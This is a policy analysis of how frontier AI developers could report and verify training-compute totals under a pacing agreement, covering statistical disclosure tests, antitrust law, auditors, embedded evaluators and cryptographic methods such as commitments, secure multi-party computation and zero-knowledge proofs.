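Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the chips that five large American developers were using at the end of 2025. These estimates cover all uses, so they are only a rough guide to how unequal the developers' training compute might be. The table applies the tests with a minimum of three contributors, a maximum of 75% for the largest two, and p at 20%. Agencies choose their own values and often keep some secret.

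| Test | A, B, C and D | Same total with one breach | Epoch AI's five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | 4, pass | 4, pass | 5, pass |
| Share of the largest two | 73%, pass | 79%, fail | 54%, pass |
| p-percent | 65%, pass | 30%, pass | 161%, pass |

So a total from only a handful of developers can pass the usual tests if none of them is far ahead. But the tests protect a developer that is far ahead, which is the one the others most need to know about under a pacing agreement. In the case with a breach, the total fails the dominance test, so the collector should withhold it. The members would then learn from its absence that somebody had probably made a very large training run.

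The p-percent test also assumes that contributors know nothing about each other except that no figure is below zero. Rivals know much more than that, but an exact total still might not help them much. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent, an exact total would narrow Google DeepMind's estimate of OpenAI's chips by less than a fifth.

Differential privacy is a stricter method that makes no assumption about what rivals already know. The collector adds random noise to the total, so that each published value would be almost as likely whatever any one contributor's figure was. In the usual version the noise has a typical size of

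Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one contributor could change the total, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. In the running example one figure could be anything from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, so Δ is about 10²⁷. With ε at 1, a common choice, the noise is typically about 10²⁷, slightly more than the total itself. If 1,000 developers contributed an average of 2.4 × 10²⁶ each, the same noise would be only 0.4% of the total. The method therefore suits a census much better than an industry with four or five members.

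### Competition law on sharing data

Companies that exchange data through a collector also have to consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal. Courts usually look at its likely effects, because the same statistics can help a company plan or help a group of companies fix prices.

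From the 1990s until 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered a "safety zone", a set of conditions under which they would not normally challenge an exchange of information. They wrote it for surveys of prices and pay in health care, but companies in other industries used it as a rule of thumb. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic needed at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25% of it, and the results had to keep readers from identifying any contributor's figure.

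The total for A, B, C and D would have failed because four contributors are too few and, unless all their figures are equal, at least one must exceed 25%. A total for Epoch AI's five developers would have had enough contributors, but two of them slightly exceed the 25% limit. On the median estimates, OpenAI has 28% of the chips and Google DeepMind has 26%. A sixth developer with the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s would have brought both below 25%.

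The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. One of the department's concerns was that modern software can extract useful information from old or aggregated data. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. An exchange that meets the old conditions may still be legal, but companies can no longer assume it is.

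A more recent case suggests that three months may now be too short. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would let the company train its software on landlords' private data only if the data was at least 12 months old. But compute figures go out of date much faster than rents, so a regulator might accept a shorter delay.

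Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, aggregated data raises less concern when any one company's figure is hard to recognise, while exchanges between a few companies in a concentrated market raise more. The guidelines don't set a safe number of contributors or a safe age for data. They are especially strict about sharing information about current and future production capacity and the features of future products. A total for last year's finished training runs is therefore easier to defend than a total for the runs developers plan for next year, although the plans would be more useful for pacing.

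Publishing the total also looks better than circulating it only among the members, since customers and regulators get the same information. But a safe total doesn't make the underlying agreement legal, and in September 2026 a group of consumers sued over the agreement itself.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The case began on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in northern California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. It seeks triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

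The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown would give subscribers less value for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the leading labs to coordinate. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he hoped they could agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. Amodei had also written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company wouldn't wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy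 chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

According to Stan, the complaint uses the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and several executives welcoming the same essay may not amount to one. The weeks of joint work look like a greater risk for the companies. In early December the suit was less than three months old, too soon for a trial to have tested these arguments.

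The suit targets the alleged agreement to slow down and doesn't appear to concern data exchange. The plaintiffs could make the same claim even if the companies had never shared a figure, so a well-protected total would be no defence. It could even help the plaintiffs, because companies that jointly set up a system to monitor a slowdown have probably agreed to slow down.

The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption, Huamani reports. The companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration has criticized the request, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption. A law that required developers to send their figures to a statistics office would avoid much of the legal risk, because the companies wouldn't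 need an agreement with one another.

### Estimating the total from outside

Outsiders can publish an industry total without the developers' consent. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the five American developers use, expressed as the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| Developer | End of 2024 (millions) | End of 2025 (millions) | 90% interval, end of 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
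| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 1.47 | 6.13 | |

The total grew just over fourfold in 2025. It is also more reliable than most of the figures it adds up, because independent errors partly cancel. DeepMind's figure could be off by about half in either direction, but if the five errors are independent, the total for 2025 is probably within about 20% of the true value. A fall in growth from fourfold to twofold a year would probably be detectable at that precision, but a slight slowdown would not be.

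The estimates still depend on what companies choose to reveal. Epoch AI starts from OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and converts power into chips using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so the estimate relies on a competitor's guess. Epoch AI also had to judge how much of Google's computing power goes to DeepMind, and allowed a range of about a third to two-thirds. These estimates would get worse if companies became more secretive, but a collector with the exact figures would be unaffected.

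A bigger limitation is that the estimates count all the chips a developer uses, whether for research, training or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its chips for research and training in 2025, and a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's compute for research and training therefore grew more slowly than the table suggests. A developer could also honour a pacing agreement by moving chips from training to serving customers, and its figure in the table wouldn't change.

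The estimates also could not reveal a single oversized run. At 40% utilisation, 6.13 million H100s could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. E's secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use 1.3% of that, far less than the margin of error.

Outside estimates cover companies that would never report to a collector. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. That means the five developers were using 38% to 51% of the world's working AI chips, and Epoch AI thought the share was probably under half. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares were rising because both were adding computing power faster than the world overall.

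If the figure of 16 million chips is right, someone other than the five developers was using almost 10 million of them. Many of these run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other ordinary services. But a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 146,000 H100s for 100 days, or 1.5% of these chips, and a total that covered only the five developers would leave out such a run if someone else did it.

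A collector could get data on most of these chips by asking their owners instead of the developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owners know how many chips they have and who rents them, but often not what customers use them for.

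## Making a coarse or late report checkable

Outsiders can test less of a developer's report when it reveals less about its compute. If C publishes an exact total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and says the run took 100 days, anyone can work out that it needed about 117,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and compare that with what they know about C's data centres. If C reports only that it used less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost any cluster is consistent with that report. A late report is also harder to test, because the developer can see what outsiders have found out and then choose a figure that fits.

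To check a coarse or late report, readers have to rely on someone who has seen the exact records, or on a method that ties the report to those records. Auditors could start checking reports now, but cryptographic proofs of training are still far too slow for large models.

### An auditor who signs the statement

The parties first agree on the limit, the counting rule and the exact wording of the statement. The developer then lets an auditor read its records of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, and each model's design and training token count. The auditor calculates the total compute in the two usual ways, from chip time and from parameter and token counts, and investigates if the results disagree. Suppose C's job records list 117,000 H100s running for 100 days, but its parameter and token counts imply only 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips would then have run at 25% utilisation, so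 either something slowed them down or C has understated the size of the model. Once satisfied, the auditor signs one sentence, for example that every run C finished that year was at or below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An auditor with four clients would know all four totals, so one careless employee could leak more than any coarse report would reveal. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the records on their own premises and temporarily barring the auditor's staff from joining a competitor. But the verdict shouldn't be secret. If an auditor that finds a breach can only resign quietly, readers can't tell whether it resigned over the breach or over fees. It would be better to require the auditor to publish a verdict of "yes", "no" or "could not determine" on a fixed date.

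Some outsiders already work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that leading developers agreed to this arrangement in September 2026. These embedded evaluators mostly study how models behave, but at least one has seen compute data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

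In mid-October, while that work was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, although those examiners answer to the government and a bank can't end their visit.

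Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. A threshold report suits this restriction well, because an evaluator could confirm that every run stayed under a limit without revealing much that Anthropic would want to redact. METR's published work at Anthropic has concerned risk and the speed of research, so confirming this would be a new task.

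OpenAI's arrangements give evaluators less to work with. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the evaluators' access, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The list doesn't mention compute records, though it isn't exhaustive. METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and an evaluator that sees one run can't vouch for the others. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

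### What the auditor can add to a true statement

An auditor can also notice when a coarse statement is accurate but misleading. Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true factor might plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

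Anthropic's sentence was in effect a threshold report, and a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97. A developer with an estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, accurate to within 10%, would create the same ambiguity if it reported only that it was below 5 × 10²⁶. An auditor should therefore be free to comment on the wording and the margin of error without giving the figure.

### Who pays the auditor

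The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which Accenture doesn't seem to satisfy. They also wanted a time limit on the redaction process and funding that would continue after unflattering findings.

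Anthropic conceded part of this, saying that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

An auditor's conflict of interest should distort a compute audit less than a judgement about whether a model is safe, because two auditors with the same logs and counting rule should get nearly the same total. Parties to a pacing agreement could therefore let a second auditor, chosen by the developer's rivals, repeat a random part of the count. A compute limit also fits Apollo Research's proposal that evaluators should verify or falsify specific claims by developers, because a developer that says it stayed under the limit is making a claim about a specific number.

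### Penalties for a false report

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A compute figure on its own could fall outside both prohibitions. But if C promised in its framework to keep every run at or below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falsely claiming to have done so would break the law.

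The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can seek it. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, E's secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, so one maximum fine would add less than 0.1% to that cost. SB 53 also requires a developer that removes trade secrets from a document it must publish to keep the full version for five years, which may be more useful to investigators than the fine.

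American securities law is harsher. It forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. In listed companies, the chief executive and finance chief personally certify the periodic reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. But these rules protect investors, so a false compute figure would break them only if it mattered to a reasonable investor. That is easier to show for a claim about costs than for a promise to rivals.

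Liability also encourages vagueness, because company lawyers prefer claims that nobody can prove false. A statement about "most models released this year" is safer to publish than one about "every model trained this year". A pacing agreement should therefore prescribe the exact wording, so that a developer has to either make the full claim or visibly decline to. Penalties won't deter lying much unless an auditor or an employee is likely to expose it.

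### Sealing a figure now and opening it later

A cryptographic commitment stops a developer from changing a figure between recording it and publishing it. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that produce the same string.

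Suppose C wants to publish its total in six months. It writes a record with its name, the period, the counting rule and the figure, 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then draws a long random number r and publishes

h = hash(record, r)

Readers learn nothing about the figure from h. Six months later C publishes the record and r, and anyone can run the hash function on them. If the result matches h, C has not altered the record.

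Without the random number, a rival could work out C's figure by trial and error. There are only about 180 figures with two significant digits between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, so the rival could hash the record with each one on a laptop in an instant and see which hash matched. With a random number of 256 binary digits, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each figure.

A matching hash proves that C had settled on this figure by the date it published h, but not that the figure is true. C could also seal two different figures and later open only the convenient one, but a public register with one entry per developer and period would prevent this. Giving the auditor a sealed copy of r would prevent C from claiming to have lost it. If every developer, including those with nothing to report, makes an entry on the same day, the entries don't reveal who has trained a large model.

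Sealing helps most with late reports. If E has to seal its figure on day 75, it must choose any false figure before it knows what evidence will come out. Suppose E seals 4.8 × 10²⁶ and an electricity bill later points to a run twice that size. Without the seal, E could have waited for the bill and then invented a figure and an excuse consistent with it.

Developers could seal their logs as well as their totals. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe commitments that lock a large body of data into one short fingerprint, or hash, and let its owner open chosen parts later. If the developer combines the hashes of a million log entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, an auditor needs only 20 other hashes to confirm that a given entry was in the sealed set. If 1% of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.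 To recognize a false entry, the auditor still needs something to compare it with, such as data taken from the chip itself.

Any developer could start using hash commitments immediately. The software is free and standard, and committing to a total takes the same amount of work whatever the size of the training run.

### Adding up figures without a collector

Calculating an industry total normally requires someone to see every developer's figure. With secure multi-party computation, developers can calculate the total together while each keeps its own figure secret.

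Finance offers a precedent, because banks treat their risk exposures as trade secrets, which makes it hard for regulators and the public to see when the whole system is taking on too much of the same risk. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2012) presents protocols that let banks calculate totals, correlations and measures of concentration without a trusted third party. The paper illustrates them with the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Readers could follow the combined total over time, including its growth before the financial crisis, while each bank's series stayed hidden.

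The four developers can also use a common method for adding secret numbers. Their figures, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, are 30, 20, 40 and 6. Each developer splits its figure into four random-looking shares whose sum, with the thousands dropped, equals the figure (so 2,030 counts as 30). It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other developers.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | Sum, ignoring thousands |
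|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 87 | 655 | 876 | 30 |
| B | 903 | 251 | 118 | 748 | 20 |
| C | 77 | 530 | 964 | 469 | 40 |
| D | 345 | 699 | 210 | 752 | 6 |
| Published sum | 737 | 567 | 947 | 845 | 96 |

Each developer adds up the column it holds and publishes only the result. The four published sums add up to 3,096, so the total is 96, or 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. B has seen 87, 530 and 699 from the others, but it can't learn anything about their compute from these numbers because they are random.

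As with any total, three of the four developers can still pool their figures and subtract them from the total to find the fourth's. The method also does not check what each developer enters. If D used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP but enters 6 × 10²⁵, the total will be wrong and nobody will notice.

A more elaborate version could publish only the number of developers above the limit, which is better evidence for a pacing agreement than an industry total. Comparing secret numbers takes more computation than adding them, but the amount would still be trivial with four developers. The size of the training runs doesn't matter because the computation uses only each developer's total. Danish farmers used multi-party computation in 2008 to set prices in a sugar-beet auction without revealing their bids, so the technique is mature enough.

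### Proving that a figure is under the limit

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. C could use one to show that its sealed figure is at most 5 × 10²⁶ without opening the seal.

For this, C needs a commitment that people can add and subtract while it is still sealed, which they can't do with an ordinary hash. In units of 10²⁵, anyone can subtract C's sealed 40 from the public limit of 50 and get a sealed 10. To prove that this difference isn't negative, C seals the six binary digits of 10 (001010) separately, then proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the sealed difference. Readers learn only that the difference is between 0 and 63. E, with a figure of 100, would have a difference of −50, and no six binary digits add up to a negative number.

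Cryptocurrencies have used proofs of this kind for years, and a computer can check one in a fraction of a second. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies related commitments to AI training, letting a developer disclose coarse counts while hiding the details. But the proof concerns only the number C sealed. To show that the number is correct, C would have to prove something about the training run itself, which takes far more computation.

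A full proof must cover every intermediate result of the computation, in a form of arithmetic that AI chips handle badly. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to C's 100-day run, the proof would occupy C's whole cluster for about 270 years.

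Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation. In their scheme, *zkLLMPoT*, the developer instead proves how well the finished model predicts test texts. The developer seals the model before an auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. The proof could help to verify a limit on pretraining loss, but not a limit on compute, because it doesn't show how many operations produced the model.

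Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype from November 2026, proves which model gave a particular response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. For example, a developer might prove that its product runs on the model whose compute an auditor has checked. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

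| What the developer proves | Model | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full training step | A small image-recognition network | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of light fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times the step itself | Xia and colleagues |
| A sealed model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the main operations only | Liang and colleagues |
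| Which model gave a response | Models that use only some of their parameters for each token | 70 to 95 times ordinary use | Pogorelec |

The figures were measured on different hardware and aren't directly comparable, but none of the methods is close to proving how much compute was used to train a leading model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats verifiable claims about a model's training compute as a longer-term goal.

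Other methods are faster but provide less cryptographic certainty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Yonadav Shavit's proposal for inspectors to take logs from a sample of chips and check them on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. It also covers FlexHEG, a design for a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that would count a chip's operations. The design still needs research before it could withstand a determined government. Some existing chips can already run programs in a protected area and certify the result. This is fast, but as Xia and colleagues point out, users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

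### How nuclear inspectors handled a secret measurement

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem of trusting a device. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let IAEA inspectors confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons. Radiation measurements could confirm this but would also reveal secrets about the weapons' design.

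The answer was an information barrier. The detectors and a computer sat inside a shielded enclosure, and the computer checked the readings against agreed conditions, such as that plutonium was present, that its mass exceeded a set minimum, and that the ratio of two forms of plutonium, Pu-240 to Pu-239, was low enough for weapons-grade material. Inspectors saw only green or red lights. If anyone opened the enclosure during a measurement, the power cut out and the readings disappeared.

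The country that owned the plutonium feared that the device might hide a transmitter, while the inspectors feared a hidden switch that would turn the lights green for an empty container. Neither side could bring its own machine, because the other would distrust it. The engineers therefore favoured simple parts that both sides could examine. Inspectors could test the device on unclassified plutonium with known properties, and they could pick units at random, using some and taking others apart. The Initiative produced workable designs but ended in 2002, before either country had put weapons plutonium under the system.

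A computer that reads C's logs and displays only "below" or "above" would need similar precautions. C would want to be sure that the program doesn't copy the logs, and its rivals that the program doesn't always display "below". They could jointly inspect the code, then test it on invented logs with known totals, some of them over the limit. Invented logs are much easier to obtain than test samples of plutonium. But C's own systems write its real logs, so these would be easier to fake than the radiation from plutonium.

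### Compute outside the records

All of these methods check records that the developer provides, and the developer can leave compute out of those records. Suppose E does its secret run on chips that are missing from its logs, while its declared runs all stay below 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An auditor would find that the logs add up, the sealed figure would open correctly, and E could produce a valid proof that it is under the limit. E's executives might be liable for claiming that every run complied, but only if somebody found the other chips.

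Embedded evaluators have a better chance than software of noticing that something is missing, because they can talk to engineers and may hear of a project that isn't in the logs. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Other evidence of undeclared compute has to come from outside the company's records, from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images.

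## What several reports reveal together, and a worked scheme

Readers can combine a compute report with other companies' reports, financial filings and test scores to work out a figure that none of them contains, even when each report is safe on its own.

### How three harmless facts expose C

Suppose an auditor publishes the four developers' total, 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and D reports that its largest run took less than 10²⁶. C publishes nothing. A and B tell each other their own figures, 3 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶, and subtract both from the total, which leaves 4.6 × 10²⁶ for C and D together. Nobody's figure is below 10²⁵, so at this point C could have used anything from 0.1 to 4.5 × 10²⁶. But D's report puts D between 0.1 and 1 × 10²⁶, so C's figure, in units of 10²⁶, must lie between

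4.6 − 1 = 3.6 and 4.6 − 0.1 = 4.5

A and B now know C's figure to within about 11%, nearly as well as if C had published it to within 10%.

If several threshold or range reports all concern one developer's own figure, their combined expected leakage is at most the sum of their separate leakages. That rule doesn't protect C, because D's answer reveals something about C only when combined with the total and the figures that A and B share. C can't prevent this by staying silent, so the parties have to check each new report against everything already public and against what any two members could pool. D could instead have reported whether it was below the agreed limit of 5 × 10²⁶, which would have revealed nothing new because A and B already knew that D was below 4.5 × 10²⁶.

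### Converting Anthropic's spending into operations

In documents filed in autumn 2026 for a public sale of its shares, Anthropic reported a third-quarter compute and infrastructure expense of $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That is more than the expense for the whole first half of the year, which was $8.945 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

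A rival can turn the quarterly figure into an estimate of research compute:

research compute = spending × research share ÷ price per chip-hour × operations per chip-hour

The research share used here is hypothetical. Epoch AI believes research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, but sales have grown more than tenfold in a year, and serving customers also takes chips. A central guess of 50%, with a range of 35% to 65%, seems reasonable.

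The price is uncertain too. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. If the multi-year price was $1.50 per H100-hour and the short-term price was twice that, the short-term half of the spending bought only a third of the chip-hours, and the average price was about $2 per H100-hour.

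| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $9.9 billion | As filed |
| Research share (hypothetical) | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| Price per H100-hour (assumed) | $2 | $1.50 to $3 |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 40% | 30% to 50% |
| Research compute in the quarter | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 to 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The range in the last row assumes that every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a fairer range is 1.8 to 5.2 × 10²⁷. Some of the $9.9 billion paid for things other than chips, and subtracting that part would lower the whole estimate. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would raise it, because the chips' peak speed would be twice what is assumed here.

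Even the lowest estimate is more than twice the running example's limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that limit applies to one model and the estimate covers a quarter's research. A competitor needs a share report to estimate the compute of a single run. If Anthropic also stated that its largest run took 25% of the quarter's research compute, the estimate for that run would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range from 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷. A competitor could use that estimate in its planning, but the public still couldn't tell whether the run had stayed under 5 × 10²⁶.

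Anthropic has already published that safety research took about 6% of its research compute during one week in July, which falls in the same quarter. If that week was typical, the quarter's safety research used between $210 million and $390 million of compute. This estimate is tighter than the others because it doesn't depend on a price or a utilisation rate.

Spending is a poor guide to growth in compute, however. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. Compute and infrastructure took 48% of that, about $5.5 billion, so spending rose by nearly 80% in the third quarter. If Anthropic paid $1.50 per chip-hour for all its compute in the second quarter, its chip-hours rose by only a third. Spending may soon understate that growth instead, because Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper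 long-term capacity. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending had quadrupled each year while OpenAI's had tripled, and a rival that reads those rates as growth in compute could overestimate or underestimate it.

### A threshold report beside a test score

A developer that has trained many models knows roughly how much compute it needs to reach a given test score. Suppose D's model scores the same as one that took A 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and D reports using less than 10²⁶. A can conclude that D trains at least three times as efficiently. If a rival needs R operations to reach a score and the developer reports a figure below T, the developer's efficiency advantage is at least

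R / T

D's true advantage is fivefold, so A has learned a good part of the secret from a single yes-or-no answer. The bound also rises with every stronger model that D trains under the same threshold. If D's next model matches one that A would need 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the bound becomes nine. With the threshold at 5 × 10²⁶, D's first report gives a bound of 0.6, from which A learns nothing.

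Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP allows the same comparison. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the forum user nostalgebraist looked at how the companies' best scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index rose over time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If models below 10²⁶ FLOP produced Anthropic's faster gains, better methods would have to explain much of the acceleration.

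But the highest-scoring models may well be above the threshold. nostalgebraist also suspects that Anthropic's jump came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had started using a year earlier. In that case, a rival that took the scores and the threshold report as proof of a secret method would be searching for a method it already had.

### What outsiders can already estimate

A report can protect only what rivals don't already know, and Epoch AI's estimates indicate how much that is. Epoch estimated how many chips each company was using at the end of 2025, and the top of its 90% interval is 1.8 times the bottom for OpenAI, about 2 times for Anthropic, 2.5 for Google DeepMind and 2.7 for Meta's AI lab.

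The estimates rest on imperfect evidence, and different methods don't always agree. For OpenAI at the end of 2024, Epoch AI gets 384,000 H100-equivalents from electrical power and 506,000 from cloud spending. The methods disagree more for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI's memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Scaling OpenAI's fleet by spending alone would give Anthropic 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The spending-based estimate for the third quarter of 2026 could be wrong for the same reasons, but it looks plausible. At $2 per chip-hour, $9.9 billion pays for an average of 2.2 million H100s, compared with Epoch AI's 1.19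 million at the end of 2025.

A company's business partners also publish information about its compute. SpaceX's filing disclosed a reported contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Lenders' records can be more specific. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease, and names five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for its computers. At the average efficiency of Google's existing fleet, that is enough for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The lenders expect to release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so anyone who can see the payments can tell when the racks are delivered.

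Developers disclose their own capacity when it helps them. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote to investors that its computing capacity was an advantage over Anthropic. Days later, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

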